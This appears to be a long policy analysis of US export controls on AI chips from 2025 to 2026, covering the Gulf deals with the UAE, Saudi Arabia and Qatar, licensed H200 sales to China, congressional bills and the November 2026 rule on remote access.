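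The first phase is Stargate UAE, a project of G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) gave a target of 200 megawatts for 2026. He described the partnership as one of "dual investments", with Emirati money also going into digital infrastructure in the United States. According to the White House, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

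The administration used that promise to answer the charge that it was sending American infrastructure offshore. If the UAE keeps the promise fully, 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi will lead to at least 5 gigawatts in the United States. Emirati money can pay for data centers in states such as Texas or Ohio without shortening the wait for permits or grid connections.

Neither government published the number of chips. According to media reports that Just Security collected, the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips each year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and US companies operating on the campus would get the other 400,000.

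The reports did not make clear which chip model the 500,000 referred to, so the table below gives one total for H100s and another for B200s. It compares one year of chips with the Biden rule's three-year cap of 790 million TPP for a middle-tier country.

| One year under the reported UAE quota | Total TPP | Multiple of the three-year country cap |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips, all H100s | 7.9 billion | 10 |
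| 500,000 chips, all B200s | 18 billion | 23 |
| G42's 100,000, all B200s | 3.6 billion | 4.6 |
| US companies' 400,000, all B200s | 14.4 billion | 18 |

The Biden cap averaged about 263 million TPP a year. One year's supply of B200s under the UAE agreement is 68 times that amount.

This comparison makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, because the Biden rule had other routes into a middle-tier country. As an approved national operator, G42 could have held 5.06 billion TPP in the UAE by the end of 2027. Buying 100,000 B200s a year under the agreement, it would pass that level in about 17 months, so the agreement was looser for G42, but not by a wide margin. The change was much larger for American companies. Their share of 400,000 B200s a year is equivalent to about 910,000 H100s. Under the Biden rule, a hyperscaler owning the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent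 of 70,000 in the UAE, so it would have taken 13 companies of that size to deploy one year's share.

The Saudi terms were vaguer. The kingdom was to get about 1 gigawatt of computing power as part of a $600 billion economic deal. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, later spoke of 600,000 chips over three years. The United States and Saudi Arabia did not conclude a memorandum on AI until six months after the Emirati framework.

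The announcements did not say who would own the chips. Just Security noted in 2025 that G42 might own the whole cluster and rent most of it to American companies, which could give a single national project control of every chip on the site. It also expected bargaining power to shift over time. The United States can withhold licenses if it thinks a Gulf state has broken the terms, but a Gulf state that already has the chips can freeze its payments or return to Chinese suppliers. Washington's position is strongest before the chips ship, which is a good reason to settle the security terms early. As of May 2025, officials had not said what those terms were.

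### Six months of waiting for licenses

The agreements divided the administration. Officials who worried most about China disliked the scale and speed of the deals, and Just Security suggested at the time that these officials might slow license approvals or add conditions. Approvals did come slowly, and according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly withheld them until it had pressed the UAE to honor its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at continuing concern over sending sensitive technology there, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei.

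The first large approvals came on November 19, 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That limit applied to each company, for a total of 70,000, though the department's wording can be read as a joint total. Pietsch (2025) reported the per-company figure for Bloomberg in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*.

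The 35,000 chips were about a third of G42's reported share for one year and 7 percent of the UAE's reported annual quota. But even at the B200's rating, they come to 1.26 billion TPP, about 1.6 times the three-year cap for a whole country under the previous Biden policy.

Both approvals depended on what the department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) wrote that the two countries were setting a "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips and data. Outsiders could not check that claim, and this lack of transparency also bothered supporters of the policy. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman argued that the approvals created a legal path to a far larger buildup and would help the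 United States "outscale China" in total computing power. He also asked the government to publish the security requirements, so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what they had to build. He wanted a fixed period between approval and delivery, because chips lose much of their value while the paperwork is processed.

Delivery took months more. The UAE reportedly received its first order in May 2026, according to AzerNEWS's *Qatar and Israel set to receive half a million AI chips*. By July, more than a year after the announcement in Abu Dhabi, G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had permission for 35,000 chips but had received only a first batch of unknown size. If G42 had quickly won approval as a national operator under the restrictive Biden rule, it might have received more chips by mid-2026 than it did under the more generous system that followed.

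### The search for a general policy

While the Gulf licenses were pending, the administration tried to extend its approach to other countries. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. The order supports "full-stack" export packages, in which American companies offer a foreign buyer chips, data center equipment, models and applications together. This suits the aim of tying partners to American technology, because a customer who buys the whole package has more to replace if it switches suppliers. But the program does not exempt anyone from export controls, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) noted, so a package for Riyadh still needed licenses for its chips.

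The draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule would have barred exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world without US approval. It went to the White House budget office for review by other agencies, but an update to the office's website on March 13, 2026, showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported no reason for the withdrawal, only an administration official's statement that the text had been a draft and the discussions preliminary.

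A worldwide permit requirement resembles the Biden approach, and it would also have given Washington the bargaining position in every country that it had in the Gulf. According to AzerNEWS, Bloomberg reported that March that officials wanted to allow large exports only to allies that offered strict security guarantees and invested in American AI. Officials who favored bargaining and those who favored restriction could both have used such a rule. But it would have burdened ordinary trade with countries such as Japan and Germany, where companies had been buying chips freely.

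On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on other rulemaking. The same day, BIS formally published one of those other rules, for a single country.

### What the July 2026 rule changed for the UAE

In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS justified the UAE's new status by citing its position as a Major Defense Partner, its help during the US military operation against Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its own system of export controls. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country to work with local authorities against smuggling networks. Most of these reasons concern the alliance, and only the export controls and the officer bear on whether a chip will stay where the exporter sent it.

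The rule took effect on July 10. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns over chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and placed it in Country Group A:5 with close US allies. Exporters can ship many sensitive goods to A:5 countries under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces individual licenses with certifications and record-keeping. For the UAE, BIS limited the exception to recipients it approves by name.

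The license requirement for AI chips would have lapsed when the UAE moved from country group D:4 to A:5, but BIS kept it by naming the UAE in the rule. BIS then exempted transactions in which the final recipient and every end user appear on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license? | Other sensitive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
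| Government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
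| Everyone else | No | No | Not applicable |

State-owned companies and government contractors do not count as government agencies. An Emirati bank that wants 500 B200s for its own server room therefore still needs a license. Microsoft can import the same chips for its data center in Abu Dhabi without one, but giving them to the bank would be an in-country transfer to an unlisted end user, which also requires a license.

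Other companies can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS specified no role in these decisions for the Defense Department, which ordinarily helps review license applications. This would leave fewer opportunities for the kind of disputes between agencies that delayed the 2025 approvals.

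### Is the access nearly unrestricted?

Just Security wrote that the rule gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology and let G42 buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. Several law firms described the rule differently. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) disputed press reports that controlled goods no longer needed a license, because the exceptions apply only if BIS approves the recipient by name. Morgan Lewis concluded that BIS had not generally eased exports of advanced chips to the UAE.

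The lawyers are right about the country as a whole, since most Emirati companies gained nothing on AI chips. Just Security is more accurate about quantities, because the exception for listed companies covers most of the expected demand. Under the reported 2025 agreement, G42 and US companies were to receive all 500,000 chips a year. The list includes xAI and seven of the world's largest technology companies and buyers of computing power.

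The regulation also sets no ceiling on the number of chips. BIS described the new access as consistent with the May 2025 framework, but the text includes neither the 500,000 figure nor G42's one-fifth share. If those limits still exist, they rest on an unpublished understanding between governments. BIS expected the changes to save exporters only about 50 license applications a year, but the number of applications is a poor guide to the number of chips, since G42's single approval in 2025 covered 35,000.

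BIS stated that listed companies remain subject to its separate controls on dangerous uses and barred users, such as those covering weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A company headquartered in China cannot get on the list by opening an office in Dubai. Moving the chips out of the UAE is a reexport, subject to the usual rules for the destination.

The security conditions are harder to judge. BIS normally writes them into licenses, so companies that no longer need a license won't receive them that way. Just Security argued that this also removed the existing limits on Chinese companies using Emirati data centers remotely, a problem BIS took up in its November 2026 rule. Morgan Lewis expected the compliance systems that some Emirati companies had built for earlier licenses to guide what Washington would ask of others. That is reasonable, but such an expectation is weaker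 than a license condition that BIS can enforce. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary on the rule as "inaccurate" and maintained that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security.

"Near-unfettered" fairly describes the number of chips G42 may import until April 2027, but not the rule for the UAE as a whole. The only companies whose access has no end date are American, which fits the administration's claim that the Gulf buildout extends American infrastructure, though the government agencies on the list, including the armed forces, have no end date either.

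### The condition that G42 become a US company

In the introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply for renewed approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. BIS did not explain what becoming a U.S. company would require. Registering in Delaware might be enough, or the two companies might have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent or sell most of their shares to Americans.

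The condition appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. Under the binding text, the authorization ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice. Under a literal reading, G42 could meet the condition in March and still lose its place on the list in April if BIS did nothing. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the expiry date as April 10, but the date in the rule is April 6, 270 days after the rule took effect.

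Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. The outlet suggested three possible motives: Washington may have wanted a checkpoint in case technology leaked to China, it may have wanted something to trade in later talks over the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, or it may want a stake in G42 like the one it has taken in Intel. Just Security reported that Emirati officials had promised that American investors would own most of G42. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest.

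American ownership would give the US government more authority over G42 but would damage part of G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI", the promise that a government can run its systems on G42's computers without coming under foreign law. American courts can order US companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that sales pitch.

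June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expected Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring G42. She told EnterpriseAM that the gray area would last as long as the United States saw commercial interest "without evidence of risk". If she is right, the April deadline is mainly a date for the next negotiation. Until then G42 can import chips freely, and it has reason both to behave well and to import as many as it can.

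Saudi Arabia has no comparable status. Humain started with the same approval for 35,000 chips, but it holds licenses that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. Park said the likely reasons were the UAE's closer defense relationship with Washington and the BIS officer stationed there. She found no clear difference in the two countries' links to China. G42 had dropped Huawei, but Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud business in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Just Security doubted that Washington could keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel. Morgan Lewis expected the Emirati rule to become the template for others.

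### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

Critics have another explanation for the UAE's success: an investment in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi investment company, bought 49 percent of the business in a $500 million transaction. Just Security identified the buyer as the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who also chairs G42. The approval for G42's 35,000 chips and the favorable rule of July 2026 both came after the purchase.

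Democratic lawmakers questioned whether the money had influenced the chip approvals, and before the midterms they said they would investigate if they won Congress. They take control in January 2027. The White House has usually answered questions about the family's businesses by saying that the president's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest. That answer doesn't settle whether the president knows who has paid his family or whether he benefits from the payments.

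The order of events proves little by itself. Humain received an approval of the same size on the same day as G42, and nobody has tied Humain's approval to the World Liberty purchase, so the November 2025 decision may well have been ordinary policy toward the Gulf. The July 2026 rule is harder to explain that way because it favored the UAE alone. BIS's stated reasons, especially the UAE's help in the war with Iran, could account for the rule, but so could a favor. Just Security found no visible new security commitments from the UAE in return, and no concessions over its relations with China or Russia.

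Whatever the truth about World Liberty, when officials negotiate each country's access separately and keep the security terms private, outsiders can't easily tell an honest bargain from a corrupt one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, anyone could look up a country's allocation and see whether it had received more than that.

### Qatar and the threat of a tax

The administration kept making agreements after the midterms. On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promised licenses for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company, QAI, and up to 200,000 for data centers that US companies operate in Qatar. The department again described the security requirements as rigorous, but this time it named some of the areas they cover, including physical access, remote access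 and checks on customers.

The Qatari terms resemble the reported Emirati terms of 2025 more than the July 2026 rule. They set a total number of chips, divide it between local and American operators, and require continuing approval from the Commerce Department. The local company's share is one-third, compared with one-fifth in the Emirati terms. If all the chips were B200s, they would total 10.8 billion TPP, nearly 14 times the Biden cap for a middle-tier country. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) noted that the order was far larger than the 35,000 chips approved for each of Qatar's neighbors the year before.

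Three days before the Qatari announcement, Trump told reporters that he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centers in other countries. He said that China would take the data centers and that he would not allow one proposed for Finland. He also said that he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He gave no rate or starting date.

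A tax of that kind would undo much of the policy the Trump administration had followed since May 2025, under which American companies were to run most of the Gulf's data center capacity. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, called the unpredictability of US policy both a risk and an opportunity for the region, in The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Governments that agree to build on American chips for a decade are relying on Washington to keep supplying them. Brad Smith had warned that the Biden caps would make customers doubt that supply, and Trump's remark gave them a new reason to doubt it. The Commerce Department's deal with Qatar, which set aside two-thirds of its chips for US-operated data centers, depended on Trump not acting on that remark.

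## The case for selling chips to China as well

The Gulf agreements rest on the idea that customers who build on American chips will find it hard to switch. Nvidia and its allies apply the same idea to China. They argue that Chinese engineers will keep writing software for Nvidia's processors if they can buy them, and will learn to work with Huawei's if they can't. According to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, Alice Huang'ın "Çin casusu" olduğuna inanmadığını söyledi*, Jensen Huang told House members in December 2026 that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market where it could grow, develop rival technology and standards, and extend China's influence abroad.

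If Huang is right, Washington caused many of its own problems with data centers abroad. Chinese companies smuggle chips or rent them in Southeast Asia partly because they cannot buy them at home. If they could buy chips directly, US officials would have less smuggling to police and less reason to burden American companies that build in Malaysia or the Gulf.

Four years after the first controls, many large Chinese companies still relied heavily on CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, to train mainstream AI models, Business Standard reported in November 2026. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, is an exception and plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027. This dependence on Nvidia has lasted despite the controls, so it may continue without new sales. But for much of those four years, Chinese companies could still buy weaker Nvidia chips or rent stronger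 ones.

Supporters also argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Huang complained in 2025 that a $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion a quarter in late 2025, so $50 billion would have been about 22 percent of annual sales at that rate. A year later, quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, which would reduce the share to about 11 percent. The Chinese market has presumably grown too, but Nvidia does not need it to finance its next chip.

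In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, so he is not asking for unlimited sales. Nvidia had earlier asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration refused, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

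### From the H20 to the H200

The first test of the policy involved the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the controls. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licenses. The deal covered the H20 and AMD's MI308, according to UNN's *Trump announced talks between Nvidia and China after meeting with Xi Jinping* (2025).

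Beijing reacted coolly, because it wanted Chinese chipmakers to catch up. Its regulators were also investigating Nvidia on antitrust grounds. In October Nvidia said it had exported no H20s since the deal. It later reported about $50 million in H20 sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). The US government's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

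On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that they could slow China's push for its own chips by selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

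The government now took 25 percent as an import duty. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia had to bring them into the United States for inspection before sending them to China. This route may also have had a legal purpose, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that turned the announcement into a licensing policy. If an exporter meets every condition, the bureau reviews its application case by case, with no promise of a license. Otherwise, the old presumption of denial still applies.

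Besides staying under the TPP limit of 21,000, the chip must have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a processor exchanges data with its memory. It matters most when a chip is running a finished model, because the chip must keep reading the model's weights. The H200, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X meet this limit too, but the B200 exceeds it.

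BIS also capped the quantity. The aggregate TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counting from when the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold one million H200s to American customers since launch, it could send 500,000 to China. The cap is generous for an established chip, because several years of American sales count toward it. It also prevents Nvidia from selling another chip designed only for China, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

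The supply certification is harder to meet. An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Asianet Newsable, citing the Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted that TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with the same 4-nanometer technology. A production line making H200s for China could therefore often make Blackwells for American buyers instead. As long as Nvidia has a backlog of American orders, it can comfortably sign this certification only for chips it has already made or for capacity that American buyers cannot use.

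A laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before export, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, have no financial stake in the deal and not be under Chinese control. The tests confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed, but they cannot show who will use them.

BIS relies on information from the buyer about who will use the chips and how they will be secured. The exporter must describe the Chinese customer's physical security and how it screens its users, and must certify that no military or intelligence user will have the chips or access them remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its tenants may share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named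 in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this rule would stop a tenant from publishing its model's weights for anyone to download, which many Chinese developers do.

BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it saw fit, but it has few methods available inside China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, nevertheless defended the policy in January, saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

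### Easier access inside China than outside it

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The table shows how BIS treats the H200 on other routes.

| Route of an H200 | Treatment |
|---|---|
| From the United States to a user in China | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| From Taiwan or another country directly to China | Presumption of denial |
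| From one user in China to another | Presumption of denial |
| From the United States to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| From the United States to an American company's data center in Malaysia | No license; since November 2026, only if the company reports its shipments |

Nvidia's argument gives no reason to treat the Chinese company's site in Malaysia more strictly than its site in China. The company's engineers would depend on CUDA just as much in Johor as in Shanghai, and Huawei would lose the same sale. Security does not explain the difference well either, because a Malaysian government that wants to stay on good terms with Washington might let US officials inspect the building, while Beijing almost certainly would not.

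The difference makes more sense as commercial policy. It leaves data centers in Southeast Asia to American and local operators, who can rent capacity to Chinese customers. But those rentals undercut the H200 policy. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Blackwells in Malaysia, so it had less reason to buy older chips at home. Now that BIS restricts large rentals too, Chinese companies should want H200s more than they did when the rule came out.

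### What reached China

By mid-May 2026, the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered H200 chips to any of them, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). In August, Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that the Chinese government had restricted some of the sales.

Deliveries picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter ending October 25. That was about 2 percent of its revenue, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* noted. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

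Nvidia did not say how many chips the $2.4 billion bought. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, it would have bought 60,000 to 80,000 chips, with a combined TPP of about 0.95 billion to 1.27 billion if all were H200s. The upper figure matches the combined TPP of the 35,000 Blackwells that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025.

Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. They would be worth $18 billion even at $30,000 each, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales in that quarter. If the number is right and the chips were within BIS's cap, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips already count as exports to China.

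On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and expected no further sales. Colette Kress, who ran the company for 11 days that month between Huang's resignation and return, gave no reason. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators after the scandal that had forced Huang out. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that China had already been refusing most deliveries (*Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, The Vanguard USA, 2026). With 600,000 chips stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more.

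Beijing began managing demand as soon as Trump made his offer. In December 2025 officials from China's economic planning agency and its industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they expected to need. According to Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, the officials considered requiring companies that wanted H200s to show that they were also buying Chinese chips from Huawei or Cambricon, a smaller chip designer. Chinese media had also reported that Beijing was telling state enterprises and government bodies to avoid Nvidia's products on security grounds.

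These purchasing rules weaken Nvidia's case. Huang blames US controls for giving Huawei a protected home market, but Beijing imposed its own restrictions when Washington loosened its controls. US policy alone cannot reopen the market, and the US is less responsible for the dilemma over data centers abroad than he suggests. His supporters can reply that Beijing distrusts American supply because of the bans, and that Chinese companies still want the chips. So few H200s have entered the mainland that nobody has tested whether large sales would slow Huawei.

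### Why opponents would refuse the sales

Opponents of the sales base their argument on China's shortage of computing power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that refusing to sell was the right strategy because sales would boost Chinese industry. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it, like Nvidia, has a commercial interest in whether the sales go ahead.

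When Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, developers were still training leading models on chips of the same generation, called Hopper, though he has described the H200 as "semi-obsolete". As of December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips, including the top seven, according to the Institute for Progress. More powerful clusters have since been built. A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and networking.

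The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, which gives an idea of how much the sales could add. That is 12 times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a middle-tier country, and a little over half of what the UAE's reported yearly quota would provide if the UAE bought only B200s. Under the January rule, Nvidia could in principle have delivered all of these chips to China, which the United States regards as its main rival in AI.

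Opponents also dispute that sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers. The effect depends on whether those companies are now limited by demand or by production. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers, every H200 sold in China takes an order away from it. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, H200s add to China's total supply. In the second case, Washington can slow Huawei more directly by restricting the machines that make chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead.

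Military use worries Congress most. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said at Huang's December 3 hearing that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The January rule forbids such use, but the safeguard depends largely on what Chinese buyers tell the exporter about their customers.

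### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, three days after the administration announced its rule on remote access. The meeting produced no known change on chips. Trump did not raise them in his opening remarks, and the Chinese government's account did not mention them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI in general.

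Trump told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China in "two years or three years", once the company had something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. He applied the same reasoning to the H200, saying that China may buy chips American companies have moved beyond. Since his term ends in January 2029, the Blackwell decision may fall to his successor.

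Chips are also part of a wider bargain. In their 2025 trade truce, the US and China reached an understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. US officials complain that the US is receiving too few rare earths, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November rule. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Either government could raise chip sales again there, regardless of how they might affect Huawei.

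### Bills to give Congress a say

Some members of Congress want to take part of the decision away from the president. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which borrows its procedure from the review of large foreign arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses for China, and Congress could then block a license by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

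A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. A president who wanted the sale would presumably veto it, so the procedure would mainly give Congress time and publicity. Mast's bill would also have revoked existing licenses and barred new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy on AI exports, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*. It exempted trusted American companies that ship chips abroad and keep control of them, so a US hyperscaler could still have built data centers in the Gulf.

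David Sacks endorsed a post that accused the bill of limiting Trump's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales, although the bill only let Congress block licenses, not grant them. Mast dismissed her criticism as Nvidia's talking points, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Another proposal, the SAFE Chips Act from the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons, would have written the existing restrictions into law for more than two years.

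The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, from Jim Banks and Warren, uses a ban instead of case-by-case review by Congress. Eastland reported that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and that it includes provisions against remote access. She does not mention the 30-day review in her account of the version headed for the defense package. Congressional leaders also cleared the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track chips sent abroad.

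If Congress passes the package in December, an 18-month ban would run until about June 2028. Trump says he will allow Blackwell sales in November 2028 at the earliest, so the ban would mostly hold him to what he already says he will do. It would not cover the H200, which Nvidia could still apply to sell under the January rule, and Beijing would still decide how many could enter the mainland.

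## The case for controlling who uses the chips: the November 2026 rule

A Chinese developer that rents 10,000 Blackwells in Malaysia can train the same model it could train on 10,000 in Shanghai. Some officials and members of Congress therefore think the government should worry less about where a chip is and more about who uses it. On this view, US companies may build data centers wherever they find electricity and customers, as long as they screen out Chinese companies or get permission to serve them.

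The position is compatible with most of what the Trump administration wanted from the Gulf agreements, because it does not limit the number of chips in a country. For the same reason, it would not satisfy supporters of the Biden caps. It would also not satisfy Nvidia, which wants Chinese engineers to keep using American chips.

Supporters can also argue that the controls were inconsistent, because the headquarters test kept Chinese companies from buying chips abroad but apparently left them free to rent chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in November 2026 that it wanted to bring the protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. The dangers listed in the rule included better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, and a Chinese company could contribute to any of these from a rented server.

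Controlling who uses the chips is difficult in practice because only the data center's operator knows who its customers are, and the operator may know only the name of a reseller. Control therefore depends on what operators find out about their customers and are willing to disclose.

### How renting stayed outside the controls

BIS had long advised companies that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power. According to WilmerHale, companies widely cited this guidance for all kinds of cloud computing.

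The October 2023 rule required a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS did not say whether that included chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to a Chinese one. Most of the industry assumed that it did not. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip rentals for the largest training runs, but in May 2025 the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Meanwhile, according to the National Law Review, companies built data centers in neighboring countries to supply Chinese customers with computing power.

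Congress considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would expand the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's controls, to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. BIS urged Congress to pass it. The bill won some support in both parties but has not become law.

In its guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed the headquarters test but tolerated the continued use of chips that had reached data centers without a license. Less than six months later, it became stricter with data centers that serve Chinese companies.

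### What triggers the license requirement

The remote access rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5. The requirement also covers servers and related software and technology. BIS reviews applications case by case, and exporters cannot use the ordinary license exceptions.

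The threshold is small for a modern data center. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, put it at about 750 H100s or H200s. The table gives a closer figure based on each chip's TPP.

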